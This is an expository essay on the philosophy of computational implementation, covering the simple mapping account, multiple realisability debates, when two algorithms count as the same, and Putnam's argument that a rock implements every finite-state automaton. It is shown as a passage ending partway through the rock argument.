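# Which computation a physical system performs, and how a mind can match its introspected states to its hardware

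## The question from outside and the question from inside

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it performs that computation. A pocket calculator implements addition. A phone implements the programs on it, and many cognitive scientists think that the brain implements computations too. The mathematics of computation dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians worked out which functions a step-by-step procedure can compute. Their theory describes abstract objects such as the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It has no rule for deciding which physical systems implement these objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore treats this as a separate problem, the problem of computational implementation.

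Physics does not settle which computation a system performs either. A physicist who knew everything about a chip would know the voltage on every wire and the laws governing how the voltages change, but that description would not include the statement "this is a chess program". To get from voltages to chess, someone has to supply a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states of the system to states of a computation, and more than one mapping is usually available. The outside question is then which computation a system performs, given full physical knowledge of it.

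A related question is whether a system computes at all. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) asks why people say that laptops and nervous systems compute but seldom say so of stomachs, hurricanes or rocks. The fact that a computer can simulate a laptop doesn't explain the difference, because a computer can also simulate a river, and that doesn't mean the river is computing.

The inside question is how a mind can find out which physical states its introspected states are. Introspection is a system's access to its own internal states, as opposed to inference from its outward behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) contrasts it with other ways people learn about their own minds, such as watching their faces in a mirror or examining readouts of their brain activity. Someone with a toothache knows about the ache without knowing that neurons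 exist, though the ache presumably has something to do with neurons.

### A machine with two states

Both questions are easier to handle with a very small computation as an example, such as a finite-state automaton (FSA). An FSA is an abstract machine with a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Some FSAs also produce an output at each step.

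The parity machine has two states, Even and Odd, and at each step it receives either a 0 or a 1. Its table has four entries:

- in Even, a 0 leaves the machine in Even;
- in Even, a 1 moves it to Odd;
- in Odd, a 0 leaves it in Odd;
- in Odd, a 1 moves it to Even.

The machine switches state on each 1 and stays in the same state on each 0. If it starts in Even and receives 1, 0, 1, 1, it passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd. Its final state records only that the number of 1s was odd, so it is the same after three 1s as after 3,001.

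The names "Even" and "Odd" are a convenience for the reader. Renaming the states S1 and S2 would not change the machine, since a state of an FSA has no features besides its place in the table.

### Implementation as a mapping

What would a physical object have to be like to be a parity machine? Write *p* for a physical state of the object and *i* for a physical input to it. Let Φ(*p*, *i*) be the state that the laws of physics produce from *p* and *i* after one step. Let *T* be the machine table, so that *T*(Even, 1) = Odd, for example. Finally, let *f* be the mapping from physical states to machine states, and *g* the corresponding mapping for inputs. The object implements the machine, on the simplest definition, if

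*f*(Φ(*p*, *i*)) = *T*(*f*(*p*), *g*(*i*))

for the states and inputs that *f* and *g* cover. The left side lets physics run and then translates the result into the machine's terms. The right side translates first and then looks up the answer in the table. The definition requires that both routes end in the same place.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the square "commutes" when the routes agree. They point out that physicists use the same square to test a theory, by calculating what should happen from a description of an experiment and comparing that with a description of what did happen. Since no measurement is perfect, Horsman and colleagues require only that the two results differ by less than a tolerance ε, which depends on the purpose.

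The philosophical version is called the simple mapping account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to papers that Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. A physical description normally allows a continuum of states, while an FSA has only a few, so *f* cannot pair them one to one. The usual solution is to sort the physical states into groups first. *Computation in Context* (2024) includes this step in its definition, which groups microscopic states into types and then maps the types to the states of the computation. Physical states that fall outside every group, such as those of a broken or half-melted device, can be left out.

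Take a desk lamp with a push-button switch, where one press turns the lamp on and the next turns it off. An enormous number of arrangements of atoms count as "off", and *f* maps all of them to Even and all the "on" arrangements to Odd. Divide time into seconds, with at most one press in each, and let *g* map a press to 1 and a second without a press to 0. Two states and two inputs give four cases to check.

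| Lamp now | Button | Physics, then *f* | *f*, then the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | not pressed | stays off: Even | Even with 0: Even |
| off | pressed | goes on: Odd | Even with 1: Odd |
| on | not pressed | stays on: Odd | Odd with 0: Odd |
| on | pressed | goes off: Even | Odd with 1: Even |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the switch implements the parity machine. Anyone who turns the lamp off, leaves the room and finds it on later can conclude that somebody has pressed the button an odd number of times.

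The opposite labelling, with "off" as Odd and "on" as Even, also agrees with all four rows, because swapping the two names throughout the parity table gives back the same table. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a simpler object, a switch whose up and down positions represent a binary digit. Up can be 0 and down 1, or the reverse, and neither choice is more correct. For the lamp, the choice affects only where the count begins. Under the second labelling, a lamp that starts off starts in Odd, as though one press had already happened.

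Not every labelling works. If "off" still counts as Even but a press counts as 0 and the absence of a press as 1, then a second without a press should flip the lamp. It doesn't, so the equation fails. (The lamp does implement a different machine under this labelling, one that flips on 0s.) Other objects fail under every labelling. A doorbell rings while someone holds the button and is silent otherwise, so a press leads to ringing whether the bell was silent before or not. The parity machine never sends two different states to the same state on the same input, so a doorbell described by the states "ringing" and "silent" is not a parity machine, however those states are labelled.

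So the definition has some content, but it is easy to satisfy. If every state of the lamp is mapped to the single state of a one-state automaton, the equation holds automatically. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, accepts that every physical system implements that automaton, and that a system complicated enough to be interesting implements many computations at once. For example, his computer was running a text editor and a clock program while he wrote. He denies that there is any such thing as *the* computation an object performs. He wants a theory of implementation to give a definite yes or no for each pairing of a system with a computation, so the outside question is best read as a request for a list of the computations the system implements.

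It is doubtful that the simple mapping account can deliver the yes or no. Read literally, it concerns only the transitions a system actually goes through, and Putnam later used this looseness to argue that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton. Some critics think that no mapping, however strict, is enough on its own. Horsman and colleagues hold that a system computes only when something *uses* it to find out how an abstract process would end, although the user need not be human or conscious. On their view, a lamp that nothing uses to keep count does not compute parity, even though its square commutes. Shagrir adds the requirement that some of the system's physical magnitudes represent things. Chalmers rejects that addition because he thinks representation is itself too poorly understood to serve as a foundation.

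### Functionalism and computationalism

Which computation a system performs matters little for lamps and doorbells, but it matters for minds on two views. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material it occurs in. In a deliberately crude example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, anxiety and a desire to be rid of it. Some kind of neural activity plays that role in people, and something else might play it in a silicon-based Martian. Computationalists hold that having a mind consists in performing the right computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that they mean this literally and are not just comparing minds to computers. Putnam held both views in the 1960s. He proposed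 that a mind follows a machine table like the parity machine's, but much larger and with probabilities in place of fixed successors, and that mental states are states in that table. One can also hold either view without the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took thinking to be computation over sentence-like symbols in the head, and someone can accept that without agreeing that causal role defines a belief.

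Computationalists need a definite answer to the outside question because, on their view, it decides where there are minds. If a chip performs the right computation only relative to somebody's choice of mapping, then it has a mind only relative to that choice, which is hard to make sense of from the chip's side. The result is just as bad if nearly everything performs the right computation. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) combines Putnam's claim about rocks with the principle that the right computation suffices for a mind. Together they imply that a rock has a mind, so anyone who accepts Putnam's claim must either accept minds nearly everywhere or give up the principle. Schiller's general version of the threat, in *The Swapping Constraint*, is that a relation that holds trivially is no basis for mental states.

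Other sciences don't have this problem. A stomach implements some computation, but that isn't what makes it digest. Chalmers observes that if its parts were replaced with pieces of metal that had the same pattern of causes and effects, it would still implement the same computation but would stop breaking down food. Biologists can therefore study digestion without a theory of implementation. Chalmers argues that most mental properties, unlike digestion, survive any change that preserves the pattern of causes and effects among the parts. If he is right, facts about what a system implements determine facts about its mind.

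Functionalists who don't mention computation still have to map physical states to roles, and the mapping can be ambiguous. Suppose a theory defines the lamp's Even and Odd purely by role, as two states such that a press in either one leads to the other. Off and on then fit the description of Even equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionalists normally require that only one assignment of states to roles fit a given individual, and the lamp violates this requirement. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a lamp, but it would matter a good deal if the two states were pain and relief. Functionalists rely on real pain's many additional connections, to injuries, beliefs and movements, to remove the ambiguity.

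### Why a circuit diagram is not enough

Suppose the outside question has a full answer. A mind runs on a chip that contains a small toggle, which sits at either 0.2 or 1.2 volts. By introspection the mind knows two states, which it calls "green" and "blue", and it notices that they alternate. An engineer gives it a complete circuit diagram, a proof that the toggle implements the parity machine, and an assurance that the two states depend on this toggle. The mind is currently in the state it calls green. Is the toggle at 0.2 volts or at 1.2?

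The diagram does not show which physical state the mind calls "green", because it lists only voltages and states of an automaton. Comparing patterns does not help either, since a change from green to blue fits a rise in voltage and a fall equally well.

A richer diagram would get the mind further. If it showed that light from leaves drives the toggle to 1.2 volts, and the mind remembered that leaves look green, the mind could conclude that green goes with 1.2 volts. But it would know how leaves look from experience, not from the diagram. Any reason to think that the diagram depicts its own chip, and not the one next to it, would also come from experience. The mind could also attach a voltmeter to the toggle and note the reading each time it saw green. Either way, it ends up with a claim that joins the two vocabularies and that further evidence might overturn. Such claims are called bridge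 hypotheses. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, an essay on how artificial reasoners should form beliefs about themselves, uses the same colour and describes the task as relating a hypothesis about the transistors that compose you to the settings that you call "green".

The inside question remains even if we accept a functionalist's argument that green is 1.2 volts. On this argument, green simply is the state with a certain causal role, and the diagram shows that 1.2 volts has that role, so a functionalist may object that there is no further fact to find. But the mind has yet to learn that the state it is now introspecting is the one with that role. The philosopher Herbert Feigl held a similar view about people. According to Closer to Truth's *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels*, he took an experience and the corresponding brain process to be one event that we know in two ways, which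 are so different that it takes empirical discovery to establish that they are knowledge of the same event. Astronomers likewise had to discover that the morning star and the evening star are the same object.

Feigl, Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland all suggested, roughly, that a person with enough training in neuroscience might come to introspect neural states as neural states. A mind could then perceive its hardware directly and skip the discovery. *Introspecting brain* disputes that this is feasible. Even if it were, the person would need to learn which neural description goes with which experience before the training could work, and learning that would already answer the inside question.

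Answering the question from inside does not answer the question from outside, either. A mind that has established that its green is 1.2 volts on one toggle may still not know what program the rest of the chip is running. Artificial reasoners face an earlier difficulty. The essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* points out that the leading formal models of induction, which specify how to predict a stream of data from earlier data, do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. Such a reasoner might become very good at predicting whether green or blue comes next and still be unable to consider that one of the voltages in the world it describes is its own.

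## Multiple realisability and when two computations are the same

Like the lamp, a coin that someone turns over at every 1 implements the parity machine, with heads as Even. So does a railway switch that every 1 throws to the other side. The three objects have very little in common physically. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if it can occur in physically different systems, and they have argued since the 1960s about whether mental states are multiply realisable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

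### Putnam's octopus

Feigl and other philosophers of the mid-twentieth century held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title, Putnam (1975) says that to show this for pain, they would have to find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam takes it as certain that octopuses feel pain, so the state must be possible in the brains of molluscs as well as those of mammals and reptiles. It must also occur in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

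Putnam admits that pain might have the same physical correlate in every species that feels it. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, yet have almost the same structure, and the physical correlate of pain may have evolved in a similar way. But his opponents make the same claim about every mental state, so their theory is false if even one state, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that some such case will turn up.

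Putnam's opponents could answer that hunger is the state of being in either the mammal's condition or the octopus's. He replies only that this "does not have to be taken seriously", and much of the later debate is about whether he was right to dismiss it.

Putnam proposes that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He argues that we decide whether an animal is thirsty by watching what it does, and would not call it thirsty unless it tended to drink and then stopped. The animals we call thirsty will therefore at least seem to share a rough functional organisation, but this method doesn't ensure that they share any chemistry. The argument is reasonable, though, as Putnam says, some of the similarity results from how we sort animals. He calls his view an empirical hypothesis. He is predicting what neuroscience will find, and reports no measurements of octopus brains.

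### Fodor on money

Jerry Fodor applied the same idea to the special sciences, his term for every science other than basic physics. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) argues against the doctrine that their laws must all reduce to physical laws. Suppose psychology has a law, S₁ → S₂, by which events of one kind bring about events of another. Reducing it requires a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and two "bridge laws", S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, which match the psychological kinds to physical ones. (Unlike bridge hypotheses, these laws connect one science to another.) For Fodor, a kind is roughly a property that appears in the laws of some science.

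Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list joined by "or", and since laws also apply to hypothetical cases, the list would have to include every currency anyone could ever use. Fodor thinks it is obvious that no physical law mentions a property defined by such a list.

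Fodor accepts that every payment is a physical event, a claim he calls token physicalism. This does not imply type physicalism, which would say roughly that *being a payment* is a physical property. Similarly, each pain could be a neural event without all pains being the same kind of neural event. Fodor expected computers to widen the gap between psychological and physical kinds. If automata without neurons could satisfy psychological descriptions, so could a vast number of different systems, because one can build equivalent automata out of practically anything.

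Fodor argues that the long list is not a kind. Sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and friction causes heat, and both of these are laws. It follows that whenever there is sunlight on green plants or friction, there is carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but he denies that this is a further law of nature. He adds that his looser view explains why psychological laws have exceptions. One of the many physical states that can underlie S₁ may not lead to any of those that underlie S₂, and then the psychological law that S₁ leads to S₂ fails although no physical law has.

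### Kim on jade

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) accepts that mental states are multiply realisable, but argues that this counts against treating them as scientific kinds. Kim compares pain with jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have checked millions of pieces of jade, all green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, meaning that the green pieces found so far give no reason to expect the next piece of jade to be green. Kim takes projectibility to be a mark of laws, so he concludes that jade is not a scientific kind.

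Suppose that pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of these three states. Kim asks how pain can appear in laws if the combination "human state or reptile state or Martian state" is too mixed to appear in them. Experiments might show that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. But this happens because of how human brains work, and Martian brains work differently, so the finding gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. Fodor wanted multiple realisability to protect psychology's independence from physics. Kim thinks it instead breaks psychology up, so that there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, but no science of pain in general.

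Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, reports Fodor's reply that pain differs from jade because its list of possible realisers is open. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while silicon pains are possible even if there are none. Block thinks this helps Kim, since an open-ended list looks even less projectible than a short one. He prefers to deny that the list is so mixed. His Disney Principle, named after films in which teacups think, is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making a thing that fits a given description. A real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has, and Block guesses that nothing composed entirely of gas or liquid could think. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also push systems towards similar solutions within the limits set by natural laws. If evolution favoured the link between random pains and anxiety in us, there is some reason to expect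 it in Martians who also evolved. Block's reply depends on these constraints, and he offers his examples of them as guesses.

Kim's argument does less damage to computational states, at least where generalisations about them follow from the machine table. Every parity machine returns to its starting state after two 1s, whatever it is made of, so someone who has seen only lamps can safely predict that a railway switch will do the same, but not that it will light up. Block expects Kim to call computer science a branch of mathematics, which fits the prediction about two 1s well enough. For minds, it is hard to know whether the link between pain and anxiety follows from the system's functional organisation, as the return to the starting state does, or depends on what the system is made of, as the light does.

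### Are the brains so different?

Putnam, Fodor and Kim assumed that different species have different brain states for the same mental state. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, doubt this because neuroscientists compare species and rely heavily on psychological measures to decide what counts as one brain area. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map, whose numbers neuroscientists still use, covered monkeys and other mammals as well as people. Neuroscience's categories therefore already apply across species, and Bechtel and Mundale think we are unlikely to find multiple realisation among organic life forms, though they leave aside other cases, such as computers.

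*Multiple realizability revisited* also attributes much of the initial plausibility of multiple realisability to describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Putnam's example is hunger. An octopus that wants a crab and a person who wants a sandwich count as being in the same mental state only if we describe hunger coarsely, and their brains count as being in different states only if we describe brains finely. If we use the same level of detail for both, the two creatures may match in mind and brain under a coarse description, or differ in both under a fine one.

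Several philosophers have replied to Bechtel and Mundale. According to *Testing Multiple Readability*, they relied on the wrong evidence, homologous brain structures, which species inherit from a common ancestor. Shared ancestry explains why those structures resemble one another, so the resemblance does not show that a mind could not work in another way. The relevant test would look at traits that evolved separately, which is why an octopus is a better example than a monkey. In *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, Kenneth Aizawa separates where a function occurs from how the brain builds it. Finding a function in the same place in two brains would not settle whether they build it in the same way. The charge about detail is also hard to make exact. *What is “the grain problem”?* points out that one can list psychological properties from coarse to fine, from vision through colour vision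 to normal trichromatic vision, but that it is unclear what the matching list of brain properties would be.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro among the recent sceptics. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue for a stricter test, on which a physical difference makes for a different realisation only if it changes how the system does the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so they do not count as different realisations. A spring mousetrap and a glue trap do, because they catch mice by different means. Polger and Shapiro think that many well-known cases of multiple realisation are like the two corkscrews.

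By this test, two lamps with different makes of switch are one realisation of the parity machine, and that seems right. But the objection is mainly about how common multiple realisation is in nature. Fodor's argument requires only that multiple realisation is possible, because a bridge law would have to hold for every system that could exist, including those not yet built. Artificial systems also provide cases that pass the test. Two calculators can give the same products by very different methods, which raises the question of whether they perform the same computation.

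### From the same answers to the same text

The coarsest standard counts two systems as performing the same computation if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Algorithms, equivalence of* starts from this standard and notes that one may also require the histories of the computations, meaning their steps, to agree. Every finer standard requires some form of this agreement.

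Suppose a counter tracks the number of 1s modulo 4, so it runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. Its display shows only whether the count is even or odd.

| State | Display | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |

State minimisation is a standard procedure in computer science for finding the smallest automaton with the same behaviour as a given one. It first groups the states that have the same display, here {0, 2} and {1, 3}. It then checks whether each input sends all the members of a group to the same group, and splits the group if not. An input of 0 leaves every state unchanged, so the groups stay together. An input of 1 sends states 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, and states 1 and 3 to 2 and 0, so the members of each group again end up in the same group. Neither group needs splitting, so each becomes a single state,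 and the result is the parity machine with a display.

The result of minimisation depends on what the display shows. If we add a light that comes on only in state 0, the first grouping becomes {0}, {2} and {1, 3}. An input of 1 sends state 1 to state 2 and state 3 to state 0. Those two destinations are now in different groups, so states 1 and 3 must be separated, and the minimised machine keeps all four states. Minimisation merges two states only if no sequence of inputs would produce different outputs from them.

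The original counter and the desk lamp produce the same outputs, but the counter still has four internal states. It implements both the counter modulo 4 and the parity machine, while the lamp, described by its two states, implements only the parity machine.

Another way to compare machines is bisimulation, which David Park and Robin Milner developed around 1980. A bisimulation pairs the states of one machine with states of another. Paired states must give the same output, and whenever either can move to a new state on some input, the other must be able to move on the same input to a partner of that new state. For the counter and the parity machine, 0 and 2 are paired with Even, and 1 and 3 with Odd. The mapping *f* in the simple definition of implementation is a special case of bisimulation if it covers every state and outputs also have to match.

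For machines in which each state and input have exactly one successor, these tests all agree. Two such machines have the same input-output behaviour exactly when they have the same minimal automaton, and exactly when a bisimulation pairs their starting states. The tests can disagree when a state and input have more than one possible successor. For example, one drinks machine takes a coin and then accepts either the tea button or the coffee button. Another takes a coin and settles at random into a state where only tea works or a state where only coffee works. Both allow the same two sequences, coin-tea and coin-coffee, but the second refuses a customer who wants tea about half the time. No bisimulation pairs the machines, because after the coin the first accepts both buttons and no state of the second does.

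### Two ways to multiply

None of these tests necessarily shows *how* a system gets its answers. Block describes a multiplier made of an adder, a part that subtracts 1 and a part that checks for zero. To multiply 3 by 4, it starts with a total of 0 and a count of 3. In each round it adds 4 to the total and subtracts 1 from the count, so the total goes 4, 8, 12 and the count goes 2, 1, 0. When the count reaches zero, it outputs the total. Another device stores the products of all hundred pairs of digits from 0 to 9 in a table. To multiply 3 by 4, it looks up row 3, column 4 and reads off 12.

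The two devices compute the same function on those hundred pairs. If the time they take counts as part of the output, they differ, since the adding device needs nine rounds for 9 × 2 and two for 2 × 9, while the table takes equally long for both. An engineer could remove that difference by making both devices wait until a fixed time to answer. Their outputs would then match for every pair of digits, but a fault would still affect them differently. If the table's entry for 7 × 8 is corrupted, only that product goes wrong, and 8 × 7 is still right. If the adder starts giving 13 for 8 + 4, then 3 × 4 and all later multiples of 4 go wrong. With a larger memory for its total and count, the adding device could also multiply 30 by 40, whereas the table would need new entries.

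Most people would say that the devices use different algorithms for the same function. An algorithm in this sense is more specific than a function but less specific than a program, because two programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that the natural definition of an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs fails, because no equivalence relation fits what people mean by "the same algorithm".

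The main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The version in most textbooks divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 8 and 30 it goes to 6 and 8, then to 2 and 6, and stops with 2. The version closer to Euclid's own text subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes six subtractions for the same pair. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 30 is 2 away from 32, it goes straight to 2 and 8 without producing a 6. Mathematicians call all three the Euclidean algorithm, yet they take different numbers of steps, and a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only one of them.

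Deciding when two algorithms are the same is hard partly because people disagree. Blass and colleagues remark that the inventor of an algorithm is more likely than the author of a modified version to call the two the same. They give more weight to purpose. Suppose one program computes *g*, another computes *f*, and we want *f*(*g*(*x*)). We can compute *g*(*x*) once and store it, which is fast but may need a lot of memory. Or we can recompute each character of *g*(*x*) whenever *f* needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. On a small device these may count as two algorithms. When there is time and memory to spare, the difference is a detail. A mathematician who wants to use the method in a proof ignores time and memory and looks only at the idea.

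Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation. Such a relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues doubt that judgements about algorithms satisfy this, and give the example of how Andreas Blass sorts exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each by inserting papers one at a time into their places, and then merges the stacks in pairs. With 40 papers he would make eight stacks of five. The procedure is mergesort if each stack contains one paper and insertion sort if all 40 are in a single stack, and these are two different standard methods. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but enough slight changes lead from one method to the other.

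The logician Yiannis Moschovakis has proposed an exact definition of an algorithm as a mathematical object that he calls a recursor. A recursor has three parts: a collection of partial results, ordered by how much they contain; a rule that takes the input and a partial result and gives the next partial result; and a rule that reads off the output. The computation starts from the empty result and applies the first rule until the result stops changing. Two programs express the same algorithm if we can match their partial results one to one so that the ordering and both rules agree.

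For Euclid's method, a partial result is an incomplete table of greatest common divisors, and each round fills in more of it. Any matching of the kind Moschovakis requires preserves the round in which a given answer first appears. The answer for 1 and 1,000 appears in the first round if division is a basic operation, but in the thousandth if subtraction is used instead. So his definition counts the two versions as different algorithms, although we usually call them the same one. The result also depends on which operations we treat as basic, which we have to decide before applying the definition. The definition gives a precise answer for each choice, but it does not supply the single, all-purpose notion that Blass and colleagues reject.

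The strictest standard counts two programs as the same only if their text is identical. Renaming a variable then produces a different program, which usually seems absurd. But Blass and colleagues point out that the difference can matter, since many compilers will crash if someone replaces a variable's name with the entire text of *War and Peace*.

### Minimisation and behaviourism

The choice of standard matters for functionalism. Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists want a mind's inner organisation to count as well. Chalmers, in the paper that discusses Putnam's rock, argues that functionalists who describe minds as finite-state automata may not be able to distinguish their view from behaviourism.

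Suppose two systems would behave alike in every circumstance, and each has its mental properties because it implements some FSA. By minimisation, both also implement the same smaller automaton, which suffices for all of that behaviour. Minimisation even reduces a device that tests for primes but always outputs zero to the same single state as a device that only outputs zero. Chalmers adds a principle he finds plausible, that if a system implements two automata that each suffice for its behaviour, and the richer one implements the simpler one, then its mental properties come from the simpler one and the remaining structure is irrelevant. Both systems then have the same mental properties, because those properties come from the same automaton. This makes mental properties depend only on how a system would behave, as behaviourists claim.

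Chalmers concludes that a functionalist who wants to avoid this must reject either the principle or FSAs as the basis of cognition. He replaces FSAs with combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), whose states are lists of separate parts, each with its own rule of change. A system implements a CSA only if it has distinct physical parts to match, which is a much stronger requirement than for an FSA.

One can also question the principle, because it treats structure as irrelevant whenever behaviour would be the same without it, and a functionalist has no obvious reason to accept that. The adding device has a running total that the table device lacks. If one person got the product by adding and another by recalling it, we would ordinarily say that different things went through their minds.

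How serious a threat the argument poses in practice depends on which behaviour we include. Suppose someone silently counts modulo 4 but announces only "even" or "odd". They could still give the remainder if we asked. That possible answer is part of their input-output behaviour, so minimisation keeps the four states apart. People can answer many such questions. Minimisation would merge only states whose differences could never show up in an answer, a delay or a slip, and a system that cannot report on its own workings will have more of these than a person does.

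### What a known state leaves open

Putnam notes that someone who knows which state of its machine table a system is in knows a good deal about what the system is likely to do next, but need not know how that state is physically realised, since the table does not specify this. The same holds for a mind that knows its state by introspection. If all it knows is that it is in Even, it cannot tell whether it is running on a lamp, a coin or a railway switch. If hunger is multiply realisable, a mind cannot tell just from knowing that it is hungry whether it has the brain of a mammal or of an octopus.

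Critics of multiple realisability narrow the range of hardware a mind could have. If Block is right about the Disney Principle, a mind that knows it is thinking can rule out being a teacup and perhaps a cloud of gas. Kim holds that within one type of physical structure, a mental state occurs exactly when a certain physical state does. A mind that knew its structural type, and how mental and physical states correlate in that type, could then work out its physical state from its mental one. But it would need observation to learn the type and the correlations, because introspection alone would not reveal them. Knowing which function it computes also doesn't tell a mind which algorithm it uses. A mind that notices only that 12 comes to it when it thinks of 3 × 4 cannot tell from this whether it added or looked the answer up.

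The mental state could still be physical, because we can know one thing in two ways, as we know Venus both as the morning star and as the evening star. Putnam accepts this, although he denies on other grounds that pain is a brain state.

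## Putnam's rock: how a loose mapping makes everything compute everything

Multiple realisability means that one computation can run on many kinds of hardware. By the late 1980s some philosophers were arguing for something like the converse, that a single ordinary object runs an enormous number of computations, perhaps all of them. If they are right, we learn very little about a brain from hearing that it performs a certain computation, because a chair may perform it too.

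### A pail and a wall

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Hinckfuss came up with an early version of the argument in the 1970s, and William Lycan discussed it in print in 1981. A pail of water contains a huge number of microscopic processes. Some of them might happen to match, at least for a short time, the steps of the program that a functionalist attributes to a human mind. The functionalist would then have to accept that the pail briefly had a human's thoughts. The example relies on the number of processes and includes no method for finding the match.

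Searle (1990) is less tentative in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, where he claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in the brain. Searle thinks this follows from the textbook definition of a computer, which only requires states that someone could treat as 0s and 1s. This lets a computer be made from very different materials, and one cognitive scientist has suggested using trained pigeons, whereas a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made from. But almost any object has states that someone could treat as 0s and 1s.

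Searle offers no proof, and Shagrir complains that Searle doesn't clearly separate the claim that every object runs some program from the claim that a particular wall runs the word processor WordStar. The philosopher Jack Copeland later proved a version of the claim about the wall, for computers that keep their data in storage locations called registers. His proof assumes that a register can be in different parts of the wall at different moments. Copeland went on to criticise the notion of implementation that allows this, instead of concluding that walls run word processors.

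Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He doesn't think this would help computationalists, because 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, and a system has them only relative to someone who assigns them. A possible reply is that someone has to decide to call the desk lamp's "off" state Even, but they don't then get to decide whether a press takes the lamp from Even to Odd. Chalmers, who wants a definite answer to whether any given system performs any given computation, replies to Searle along these lines.

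### Seven minutes of a rock

Putnam offered a proof, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. The next state of such an automaton depends only on its current state. CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind* describes an open system as, roughly, one that matter and energy can enter and leave. A granite rock is open because it erodes and the sun warms it.

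The proof relies mainly on Putnam's Principle of Noncyclical Behaviour, the claim that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state twice. A system's maximal state is its physical make-up in perfect detail. Putnam argues that this state never repeats because every ordinary system receives electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he accepts the principle for the sake of argument. Even without it, the theorem would cover every system that does not repeat itself, so the problem would remain.

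1. Choose an automaton. Putnam's has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other. (The parity machine behaves like this if it receives a 1 at every step.) Starting from A, it goes through ABABABA.
2. Choose a rock and a period of time, say from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the period into seven minutes.
3. Let *s*₁ be the collection of all the maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let *s*₂ be the collection for the next minute, and so on up to *s*₇.
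4. Let the rock be in physical state *a* whenever its maximal state belongs to *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in physical state *b* whenever it belongs to *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
5. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through *abababa*, which the mapping translates as ABABABA, so every change in the rock matches a change in the automaton. The principle matters at steps 3 and 4. If the rock's maximal state halfway through the first minute recurred halfway through the fourth, it would belong to both *s*₁ and *s*₄. It would then count as both A and B, so no consistent mapping would exist.

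The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If the automaton goes from A to B to C and back to A, we group *s*₁, *s*₄ and *s*₇ as A, *s*₂ and *s*₅ as B, and *s*₃ and *s*₆ as C. For a longer computation, we divide the time into more stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a simpler version in which a rock warms in the morning sun from temperature *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If we count *T* and *T*+2 as 0 and *T*+1 and *T*+3 as 1, the rock has produced 0101.

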